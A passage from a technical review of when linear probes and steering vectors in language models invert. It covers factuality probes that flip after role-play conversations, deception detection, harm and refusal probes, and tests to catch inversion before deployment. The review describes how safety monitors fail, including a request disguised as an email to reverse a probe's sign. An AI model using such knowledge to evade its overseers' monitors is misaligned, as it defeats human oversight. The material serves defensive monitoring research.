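They therefore fitted a second probe on ordinary questions and opposite-day versions together, labelling each answer by whether it was factually correct. Like adding negated sentences to a truth probe's training data, this requires the probe to rank factual answers higher in both settings.

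### The sturdier probe in longer conversations

The second probe still inverted in two longer conversations. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed each one as if it had written the model's side. At several points, they asked both general questions and questions about the topic.

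In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. So the reversal depended on the subject of the question, even within one conversation. The table gives the share of Gemma's own answers that were correct, which shows a similar pattern.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
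|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret because philosophers disagree about machine consciousness, so the "factual" label on those questions is disputable. Gemma's answers about its own identity also became less reliable after the chakras conversation, so the effect may spread somewhat beyond the topic.

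Further checks make it unlikely that the reversal depended on one layer or script. It appeared about a third of the way through the model, where factuality could first be read reliably, and persisted in later layers. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. After the replayed version, all answers tended to score as less factual, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable, but the factual answers also scored below the non-factual ones.

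Adding opposite day to the training data did little to prevent reversal here, since the original probe behaved much the same way in both conversations. The training data constrained the probe's sign only in the two settings it covered. Contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, was even less stable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that were at least 90% accurate on general questions without earlier text. After a conversation, the accuracy of these directions often fell below chance, even on general questions.

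### Arguments, stories and model size

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticizes them. This raised the margin for chakra questions substantially, but not above zero. It unexpectedly lowered the margin for general questions, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

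Stories changed Gemma's representations much less than conversations did. After Gemma appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, its representations of related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma caused a somewhat larger shift.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Larger models may adapt more to their context, or the smallest may simply follow long conversations less well. In either case, a test on a small model could miss the problem. Lampinen and colleagues could not extend the conversation tests to Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without earlier text.

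### Did the model's view change, or only its role?

These reversals have two main interpretations. The conversation may have changed what the model holds true, in which case the probe correctly detected the change. Or the probe may depend on what the model's current role would assert, while the model's underlying view stays the same. Some of the tests should give different results depending on which interpretation is right.

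| Test | Prediction if the model's view changes | Prediction if the probe follows the role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite day, original probe | No reversal | Reversal | Reversal |
| Two-sided argument | A gradual or lasting change | Scores change with each side | Scores changed with each side |
| Explicit fiction | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Request to review earlier replies | Recovery if the criticism persuades | Recovery as the role changes | Partial recovery |

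The argument is the best evidence for the role interpretation, which Lampinen and colleagues favour, because if the model had been persuaded, its representations should not reverse every time the speaker changes. The similar results for replayed and genuine conversations also fit this interpretation, since reading a script was enough to cause the shift. The stories don't distinguish the interpretations, because explicit fiction is neither evidence about the world nor a strong cue to adopt a role.

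The role interpretation needs some refinement, because the sturdier probe was trained to rank answers by fact even on opposite day, when Gemma usually gave the wrong ones. The probe therefore did not simply follow what the model would say, and may instead follow what the current character sincerely believes. Someone playing opposite day still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth, but a character who claims to be a god may believe that claim.

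In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this more directly with historical characters. For each of 15 characters, they compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance once thought to carry light. They scored both kinds of statement with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements.

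On Llama 3.3 70B, a prompt describing the character made the model identify as that character every time. For all 15 characters, it also raised the probe scores of falsehoods the character would believe relative to those the character would reject. But the shift was small and did not move the believed falsehoods into the range typical of true statements. If the probe followed the character's beliefs, the shift should have been much larger. A direction that separated the two kinds of falsehood was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

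Training could change the scores more than prompting did. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 replies in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. Training a written description of the character into the model raised them by 0.12. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

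Sturgeon and colleagues also challenged the models after they had asserted false claims. The lightly fine-tuned models defended believed falsehoods 14% of the time, while the deeply trained ones defended them 62% of the time. Such tests help define "belief" by something other than the probe's score. A claim that the model defends and uses to reason about other questions is more likely to reflect a changed view than one it drops when challenged. Lampinen and colleagues did not run comparable tests after their conversations.

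It isn't clear why role prompts caused only a small shift when the chakras conversation caused a reversal. The placement of the statements may be one reason. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) objects that the role-play study put false statements in the user's message, so the model might not have made those claims itself. That could weaken the effect of a role, but Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own reply.

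The conversations also differed from the role prompts in content. In the chakras script, the model spends several turns making claims about the topic of the questions, whereas a description of Darwin need not mention the aether. The probe may partly measure whether an answer fits the preceding text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), an earlier study of four models, found that context noticeably moved sentences along truth directions even when it was irrelevant to their truth. Such an effect would explain why topic questions changed most, though a simple preference for consistency would also predict a larger effect from the stories.

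A model instructed to deceive should still represent the truth internally, so deceptive instructions may be a cleaner test. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. Under deceptive instructions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could predict the model's answer under all three instructions. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives while later layers change which word the model outputs.

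Each kind of instruction had its own probe, trained with the instructed answer as the label. When a model inverts nearly every answer, predicting its answer and predicting the truth require almost the same direction with opposite signs. High accuracy within each condition therefore shows that the information is available, but not whether its direction stayed the same. Finding that out would require training a probe under honest instructions and testing it under deceptive ones.

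Ying and colleagues ran a partial version of that test by prompting the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ordinary truth probes then scored close to chance, so the prompt had evidently disrupted the truth ranking, but the probes did not consistently follow the expected answer either.

The correct interpretation matters for lie detection because a model that repeats a false claim it has genuinely adopted is mistaken, not lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that prompts can change a model's beliefs this way, citing a Gemini model that was very hard to talk out of an assigned identity as Qwen. *Did you lie?* (2026) acknowledges that some of its role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt false beliefs. A model's replies alone cannot show whether it believes a claim or is only playing a role. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language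 Models* (2025), for example, defines belief by stated answers and actions, which would change in either case.

The distinction matters less to an operator who wants to detect false information, because the probe gives the false answer the higher score in either case. The experiments show this failure clearly, but they cover only a few conversations and don't identify the mechanism. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing, so the measurement could contribute to the shift.

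### Implications of the ethics result for harm probes

The reversal of the ethics direction shows that probes for moral concepts can fail in the same way as probes for factual questions. They can separate examples cleanly in isolated prompts and then invert after a few turns of chat. Developers therefore cannot assume a harm probe that works on single requests will keep its sign in long conversations.

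The result does not show that harm probes invert there. The ethics test used the original kind of probe, trained without any earlier conversation, and the opposite-day prompt explicitly asks for wrong answers. The test also scored the model's answers, whereas many harm probes score the user's request. A request for malware is still harmful on opposite day, even if the model should respond to it differently. A probe may be more likely to invert when the model's role changes if it scores the model's replies, or tokens where the activations mostly reflect whether the model will refuse.

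The most relevant evidence on harm suggests that its representation does not generally reverse during a conversation. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate over successive turns in three models, although directions from single prompts often aligned poorly with those from conversations.

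### Why a rotation of 35 degrees does not flip the sign

Retraining a model can disturb a probe much less than a conversation does, even though only retraining changes the model's weights. Tsatsos trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on text from its larger R1 model, and the other was the original developer's chat model. The probes kept a similar AUROC on these successors, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30° to 35° in the reasoning models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models.

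The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. These changes are far from an inversion, which would have required a fall of roughly 0.4 on XSTest. The probes could still work less well on the successors, because the uncertainty ranges on XSTest include losses of 0.045 or slightly more.

The cosine of the angle helps to explain why. For a difference-of-means probe, w equals Δ, so

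w·Δ′ = |Δ| × |Δ′| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the old and new class differences. The lengths are positive, so the sign depends only on cos θ, which is positive for any angle below 90°. If both classes also form equally spread, round Gaussian clouds, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation available to the new model's own probe. Tsatsos uses this as a reference point. The table applies it to a successor whose own probe has an AUROC of 0.93.

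| Rotation | Share of separation kept (cos θ) | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.23 |

The 35° row closely matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, where the reasoning model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.930 and the base model's probe had 0.897. Across the four reasoning models, the base models' probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that hardly affect the probes' scores.

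The gap can be much larger. For the 73° rotation that Llorente-Saguer measured in a small Gemma model, the same formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.72, but the old direction scored 0.922. So the formula is better at explaining why a moderate rotation doesn't reverse a probe than at predicting how well the probe will work.

Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the safety directions. All these tests used single prompts without a chat format, so they don't show how the transferred probes would behave late in a conversation.

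Sturgeon and colleagues measured larger rotations in truth probes after retraining. The cosine between the old and new probes was about 0.58 (an angle of about 55°) for the broadly misaligned Llama model and averaged 0.40 (about 66°) for the deeply trained characters. In the character models, the original probe still detected that scores rose for falsehoods the character would believe, but only the retrained probes detected that scores fell for modern truths the character would reject.

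## Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Like a probe, a steering vector can have the wrong sign for some inputs. Developers usually compute it as the difference in mean activations between examples with and without a behaviour, so adding it should make the behaviour more likely.

### Steerability

Researchers often measure the effect with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. A model gives each candidate for the next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, so a positive value means the answer that shows the behaviour is more probable.

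In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) add λv to the activations, where v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. They measure the logit difference at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line to the results, and define steerability as the line's slope. A negative slope is anti-steerability, because adding more of the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

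The table gives invented logit differences for five inputs at three strengths.

| Input | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

This vector looks effective on average, but it steers two of the five inputs the wrong way. Reversing it would fix those two but steer the other three the wrong way.

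### Almost half of the inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure steerability for individual inputs. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions about traits such as accepting correction or preferring small immediate rewards. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector from some of the questions and applied it to others. On several datasets, the vector steered almost half of the inputs the wrong way, even though the test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

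On some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one below zero, which suggests that some property of the questions determined the sign. Tan and colleagues examined two candidates: whether the answer showing the behaviour was option A or B, and whether it was "Yes" or "No". These explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others.

The models were easier to steer towards some answers than others. "Yes" was generally easier than "No", while the easier letter depended on the dataset. Unbalanced training data cannot be the reason, because each arrangement occurred equally often. If the slope is 3 when the behaviour is option B and −1 when it is option A, the average slope is 1, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not help, because the correction changes the logit difference by the same amount at every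 steering strength and so leaves the slope unchanged.

The researchers also changed the prompts, for example by computing a vector from plain questions and applying it after an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets where steering worked well under familiar prompts were usually those where it worked well under new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Average steerability was lower under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen. These figures compare whole datasets, so they don't show how often the steering effect changed sign on individual inputs.

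Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward for developers, who often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

Both models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are an artificial test. But *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) still found that about a quarter of its prompts hardly responded to steering at ordinary strengths. It calls these prompts anti-steerable, although it mostly describes resistance, not reversal. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

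### Agreement among the training pairs

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours steer badly. The study used 36 similar datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

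The consistency of the training pairs was one predictor of how well steering worked. Each pair contains the same question twice, once with each of the two answers, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. If two pairs have differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either of them. Datasets with higher cosine similarities between the individual differences and their average had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

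The pair differences varied considerably in direction even where steering worked. On the most steerable datasets, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the average vector, and on the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their mean cosine with the average vector is the inverse of this ratio, which gives roughly 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least.

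Braun treats the answer-letter effect as one case of this disagreement. Rewriting the training prompts did not solve it. Seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. With every kind, between 29% and 43% of test questions moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that a single added vector is too simple to change some behaviours reliably. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and, as Braun acknowledges, is correlational.

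The other predictor was how well the two classes separated along the steering vector, relative to their spread. On datasets that steered poorly, the classes overlapped along the vector, but Fisher's discriminant could still separate them. The activations therefore seem to contain information that a probe can detect but a steering vector cannot use. This is weak evidence, though, because Braun fitted and checked the discriminant on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. In that many dimensions, a linear boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

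*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the separation between classes did not predict steering success (R² = 0.002). It measured separation as the size of the gap between the classes, apparently without dividing by their spread, and success as how strongly the model's output expressed each trait. The two results may therefore be compatible, but they don't give developers a reliable way to predict steering success from geometry.

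### The same push at two points in a conversation

Context can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token just before Gemma 3 27B answers, using general yes-or-no questions. With no earlier text, adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes", as intended. After the conversation about chakras, adding it pushed the model's answers to questions about chakras towards "No". After the conversation about consciousness, steering worked much as it had with no earlier text. A developer who had tested the vector only in the consciousness conversation would have missed the reversal.

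The factuality probes had inverted in both conversations, so probing and steering did not fail in the same cases. The comparison is loose because the probes scored the answer token, while the steering direction came from the token before it. Lampinen and colleagues note that their interventions do not test whether the probes' own directions influence the model's answers.

### Does an inverted probe imply inverted steering?

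For a small push, the effect of steering depends on the gradient g, a vector that lists how much the behaviour measure rises per unit increase in each number of the activation. Adding λv changes the measure by about

λ × (v·g)

so an input is anti-steerable when v·g is negative. A difference-of-means probe on the same direction normally inverts when v·Δ′ is negative, where Δ′ is the difference between the class averages in the target data. The two conditions share v, but Δ′ describes how the examples differ and g describes how the rest of the model responds to a change.

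The content-and-style example shows that either failure can occur without the other. Its direction was (1, 3), where the first number is for how harmful a request is and the second is for how blunt its wording is. Suppose a developer also uses this direction to make the model refuse. If refusal depends only on content, g is (1, 0). If bluntness makes refusal less likely, g might be (1, −1).

| Δ′ | g | v·Δ′ | v·g | Probe | Steering |
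|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| (1, −3) | (1, 0) | −8 | 1 | Inverted | Correct |
| (1, 3) | (1, −1) | 10 | −2 | Correct | Inverted |
| (1, −3) | (1, −1) | −8 | −2 | Inverted | Inverted |

The gradient can differ between inputs, so one vector can have the right sign for some inputs in a dataset and the wrong sign for others. The gradient also depends on which behaviour is measured, so a vector can have the right sign for refusal but the wrong one for judgements of harm. For example, the refusal direction of Zhao and colleagues made a model describe a bomb as harmless.

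Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) provide the clearest evidence that accurate probes can steer the wrong way, in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For five concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, they computed a difference-of-means direction for each head and kept the directions that classified examples well. They then steered with each one separately.

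Some directions had the opposite of the intended effect on average, not just on a minority of inputs. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting wealth-seeking answers, yet adding more of it made the model steadily less inclined to choose them. Torop and colleagues collected 45 such directions, three for each combination of model and concept, and checked them on new questions. They selected the strongest cases, so the number does not show how common the problem is.

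Air conditioning follows the same pattern. It runs hardest on hot days, so its power use is a good indicator of heat, but turning it up cools the building. It is unknown whether these attention heads counteract a concept in a similar way.

The researchers found an indicator of the reversal inside the models. After steering one head, they measured whether the activations of later heads moved towards or away from the concept. This measure distinguished inverted from ordinary directions with an AUROC of 0.91. They used it to correct an established method that steers the heads whose directions classify best. Flipping the steering direction for heads with a negative score improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, which suggests that the original method had often been steering some heads in the wrong direction.

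### Directions that classify without controlling

A direction can also classify well without reliably influencing behaviour. An independent set of experiments in 2026, covering refusal and sycophancy in four model families, was used to argue that safety probes need a necessity check, which removes the direction from the activations and measures whether the behaviour becomes less frequent. Most directions classified held-out examples well, and steering with them had a consistent effect, but removing them did not always reduce the behaviour.

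The effect of removing a direction depended on how the researcher had fitted it. For sycophancy in Llama 3, removing the class-mean direction reduced the behaviour, while removing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect. For refusal in Gemma 2, the class-mean direction failed instead, and removing it raised refusals by 3 percentage points.

Steering along a direction can change behaviour even when removing that direction does not, because a large push may have an effect even if the direction only overlaps with the one the model uses. Removal is meant to test whether the direction is necessary, but later layers may rebuild the signal, so a lack of effect does not prove that the model does not use the direction.

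A probe can be useful for monitoring activations even if steering along its direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, just as a thermometer is useful even though warming it doesn't heat the room. But such a probe may depend on a spurious correlate of the behaviour, which is a reason to test it on data where one occurs without the other.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a related gap between classification and steering in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Of three directions connected with refusal, the refusal direction separated its classes best, but it was "causally brittle". Steering with it made the model deliberate endlessly, which is a breakdown rather than a reversal of the intended effect. A harmfulness direction changed behaviour more smoothly, though steering strongly with it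 damaged the model's abilities.

### Many refusal directions with one effect

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different reasons for refusing, such as harmful content, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Probes on these directions could rank the same requests quite differently.

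As steering vectors, the directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested them on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each group. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 88% of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 85% of the benign ones. Both exceptions used the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen 7B.

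The directions did change how the models refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led the models to mention that they aren't human, and the direction for incomplete requests led them to express confusion briefly. The researchers attribute the common effect to a core of internal features that the directions share.

This fits the gradient condition, because very different vectors can all have a positive v·g. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, yet both have the same effect on a model whose refusals depend only on the first number. The effects may also look similar partly because Joad and colleagues chose strengths that brought refusal close to its maximum, where differences between vectors are hard to see. Their results also show that raising refusal doesn't necessarily improve a model's judgement of harm, since accuracy stayed near 50%.

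Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report that adding a vector meant to strengthen refusal cut Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals of harmful requests from 78% to between 36% and 44%. They attribute this to a small part of the vector, about 1% to 5% of its squared length, that lies along directions in which slight changes have unusually large and erratic effects on the output. With that part removed, the vector raised refusals to between 88% and 98%.

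Azizi and colleagues report figures that suggest the original vector disrupted the model, although they describe the vector as inverted. Removing 5% of its squared length produced a vector that raised refusals instead of lowering them, yet the two vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of √0.95, or about 0.97. If the original vector simply had the wrong sign, subtracting it should have raised the refusal rate, but subtracting it at one layer gave a rate of 68%, compared with 78% without steering. At high strength, steering along the sensitive directions alone produced mostly incoherent text, which a search for refusal phrases would probably not count as a refusal.

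They also report wrong signs for sycophancy in all three of their models and for toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B. They define the measure behind these results as the gap between the probabilities of a desired and an undesired token, not how much steering changes that gap. Random vectors had the "wrong" sign on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so the unsteered models may often have preferred the undesired token already.

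The contrast with other refusal studies is probably due in large part to how researchers chose their vectors. Arditi and colleagues select a vector by its measured effect on refusals, which would rule out a candidate that lowered refusals when added. The refusal vectors of Azizi and colleagues had cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.20 with directions produced by this method.

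## Tests that catch inversion before deployment

Developers cannot use activations alone to tell whether a probe has inverted on a new kind of data. They also need either some labels from the target distribution or an assumption about how it differs from the training distribution. Labels are safer, and a few dozen can reveal a strong inversion, but finding that many harmful examples can take a lot of work.

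### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the sign

Suppose a probe gives six requests from a new source scores of 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. If the three high-scoring requests are harmful, its AUROC is 1. If the three low-scoring ones are harmful, its AUROC is 0. The activations are identical in both cases, and collecting a million more of them would not settle the matter. The general argument runs as follows:

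1. The developer has labelled training data and any number of unlabelled target activations.
2. The relationship between activations and labels may differ in any way between the training and target data.
3. Any labelling of the target data is then compatible with what the developer has observed, and so is the opposite labelling.
4. Swapping the labels changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A.
5. Unless A is exactly 0.5, the observations therefore fit both a working probe and an inverted one.

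Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on target data can be known only if assumptions about the shift leave one possible relationship between inputs and labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that even unlimited unlabelled target data generally cannot determine where each class's cut-off should be.

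The second premise is the most open to dispute, because real shifts are not arbitrary. Anyone who read the six requests could probably tell which were harmful, but that would be labelling them. The more serious objections rely on background knowledge instead of labels.

If harmful requests are rare, the smaller group of scores should be the harmful one, and this can be enough to identify the classes without labels. Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, assumed that the scores in each class follow a bell curve. Unlabelled scores then determine the two curves but not which class each belongs to, so they used knowledge of which class is rarer to match them. On six text classification tasks, they estimated a classifier's average loss on shifted data to within 4.4%, without using labels from that data.

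The rarer class made up 17% to 29% of the items in those tasks, but harmful requests are often far scarcer. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, harmless scores average 0, harmful scores average −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The probe has inverted, with an AUROC of 0.24. At a score of −1, where harmful requests are most concentrated, harmless ones still outnumber them by about 600 to 1, so a slight irregularity in the harmless scores would hide the harmful group. Even if a small group were visible, it might be something else, such as requests in an uncommon language.

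Assuming that some feature keeps its meaning is not enough to determine the probe's sign, because even unlimited unlabelled target data does not identify which feature it is. In the content-and-style example, the probe's weights were 1 for harmful content and 3 for blunt wording. Suppose the target data forms two groups, one at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 3), which the probe scores at 1 and 9. If content has kept its meaning, the first group is harmful and the probe has inverted. If bluntness has kept its meaning, the second group is harmful and the probe works. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes this point with a similar two-feature example. A developer can determine the sign if they know from another source that content is the stable feature.

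Garg and colleagues also discuss two standard assumptions, which appear in the last two rows of the table.

| Assumption | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items are rarer, and each class's scores follow a bell curve | Estimating the AUROC, including which side of 0.5 it is on | A very small harmful group may be undetectable |
| A particular, known feature keeps its meaning | Determining the sign, if the feature separates the target groups | The developer may choose the wrong feature |
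| Some unknown feature keeps its meaning | Nothing about the sign by itself | Different candidate features can imply opposite signs |
| Covariate shift: the same activation has the same chance of being harmful in both datasets | Estimating the AUROC by reweighting training examples | The training data must cover the target activations |
| Label shift: only the proportion of harmful items changes | Concluding that the AUROC has not changed | It rules out inversion by assumption |

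Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption about the shift holds. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same data implies different error rates under covariate shift and label shift.

### Why flipping the sign is no general repair

Reversing an inverted probe can produce one that fails when the data shifts again. In the content-and-style example, the original probe has an AUROC of 0.04 on labelled target data because harmful requests there are much less blunt than harmless ones. Reversing the weights to (−1, −3) raises the AUROC to 0.96, but the new probe treats harmful content as evidence of harmlessness. If the two classes later become equally blunt, its AUROC falls to 0.41.

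Flipping the probe's sign for all traffic would also reverse its ranking on inputs where it still works. Flipping it only for one kind of input, such as pasted emails, requires a reliable way to recognize that kind, and an attacker could format a request as an email to get the opposite sign. The labels that reveal an inversion are usually more useful for diagnosing the cause and retraining the probe.

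### Why confidence gives little warning

A logistic regression probe's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is its estimated probability of harm. If the probe gives every harmful item 0.9 and every harmless one 0.1, its average confidence is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 if the probe inverts completely and gives the harmful items 0.1 and the harmless ones 0.9.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of silent failure in a classifier that detects toxic comments from a language model's embeddings. They added noise to the embeddings to simulate changes from a model update. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its mistakes.

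This was a collapse to chance rather than an inversion, and the noise may have been harsher than a real update. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a rotation of about 1°, but by their formula for random noise, a strength of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions makes the noise about 0.6 times as long as the embedding, which would rotate it by roughly 30°. The harm probes that Tsatsos moved to retrained models kept a similar AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that confidence can hide a failure, but we can't infer much from it about how often updates cause one.

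More elaborate uses of confidence can also miss inversion. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence cut-off on familiar data so that the share of examples above it matches the classifier's accuracy. They then use the share of target examples above the same cut-off to estimate target accuracy. Their method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets. But for the completely inverted probe above, it would estimate 100% accuracy when the true accuracy was 0%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some shifts.

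Monitoring unlabelled traffic is still worthwhile because it can show that the inputs have changed. A change does not show whether the probe still works, but it is a reason to collect labels.

### Holding out whole datasets

A probe's accuracy on held-out examples from its training sources, the usual test, is weak evidence of how it will perform on new sources. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows this problem in a text classifier rather than a probe. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split, where training and test prompts shared templates, but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to three types absent from training.

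Fomin found that ordinary cross-validation gave malicious-prompt probes an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher than holding out each dataset in turn. Scores on official test sets were also inflated, because those sets came from the same sources as the training data. On one dataset, the Llama 3.1 8B probe was 94.5% accurate on the official test set but only 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training.

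To look for inversion, developers can extend this method to a signed transfer matrix:

1. Collect several datasets that each contain both harmful and harmless items.
2. Fit a probe on each dataset and fix its sign there.
3. Test it on every other dataset, and record the AUROC with a confidence interval.
4. Fit further probes on all the datasets except one, and test each on the dataset left out.
5. Retest any result below 0.5 on fresh examples.

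AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only harmful items, and adding harmless items from another source confounds harm with source. Pooled results can also hide an inversion on one dataset if the probe does well on the others, so each dataset's result needs to be reported separately.

A transfer matrix must show AUROC values below 0.5 unchanged. Llorente-Saguer reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which is reasonable for directions whose signs are arbitrary but would hide every inversion in the matrix.

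The matrix should also include both directions of every transfer. In Ying and colleagues' truth experiments, probes trained on expectation-inverted lies inverted when tested on ordinary statements, but probes trained on ordinary statements were close to chance on expectation-inverted lies. A developer who ran only the second test would have missed the inversion.

Testing a probe on the one dataset left out of its training is a comparatively mild check, because the training data may still include something similar. Stacey and colleagues compared several degrees of shift for probes that predict whether a model's answers are reliable, using a measure where 0 is chance. One probe, a small neural network reading the top layer of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.54 on familiar short-answer data and 0.26 in the leave-one-out test. It averaged −0.12, below chance, when trained on a single other dataset for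 the same task. Stacey and colleagues also found that 54% of the papers they surveyed tested only one kind of shift.

Large matrices produce some low scores by chance. Seven datasets give 42 transfers, so if every probe were guessing, about one result would have a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. The last step therefore uses fresh examples.

The matrix is quick to compute if the datasets already have labels, since fitting a linear probe takes minutes at most. Its main limitation is the choice of datasets. Fomin warns that if the datasets share construction methods, the test understates the problems a probe will have in deployment. Fomin also notes that the test does not measure how well a probe resists attackers who adapt to it.

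### Separating content from style

A transfer matrix can reveal an inversion without explaining it, because datasets differ in many ways at once. To isolate one suspected cause, developers can write each request in four versions that combine harmful or harmless content with blunt or polite wording. The content-and-style probe would give these average scores:

| | Polite | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 9 |
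| Harmful | 1 | 10 |

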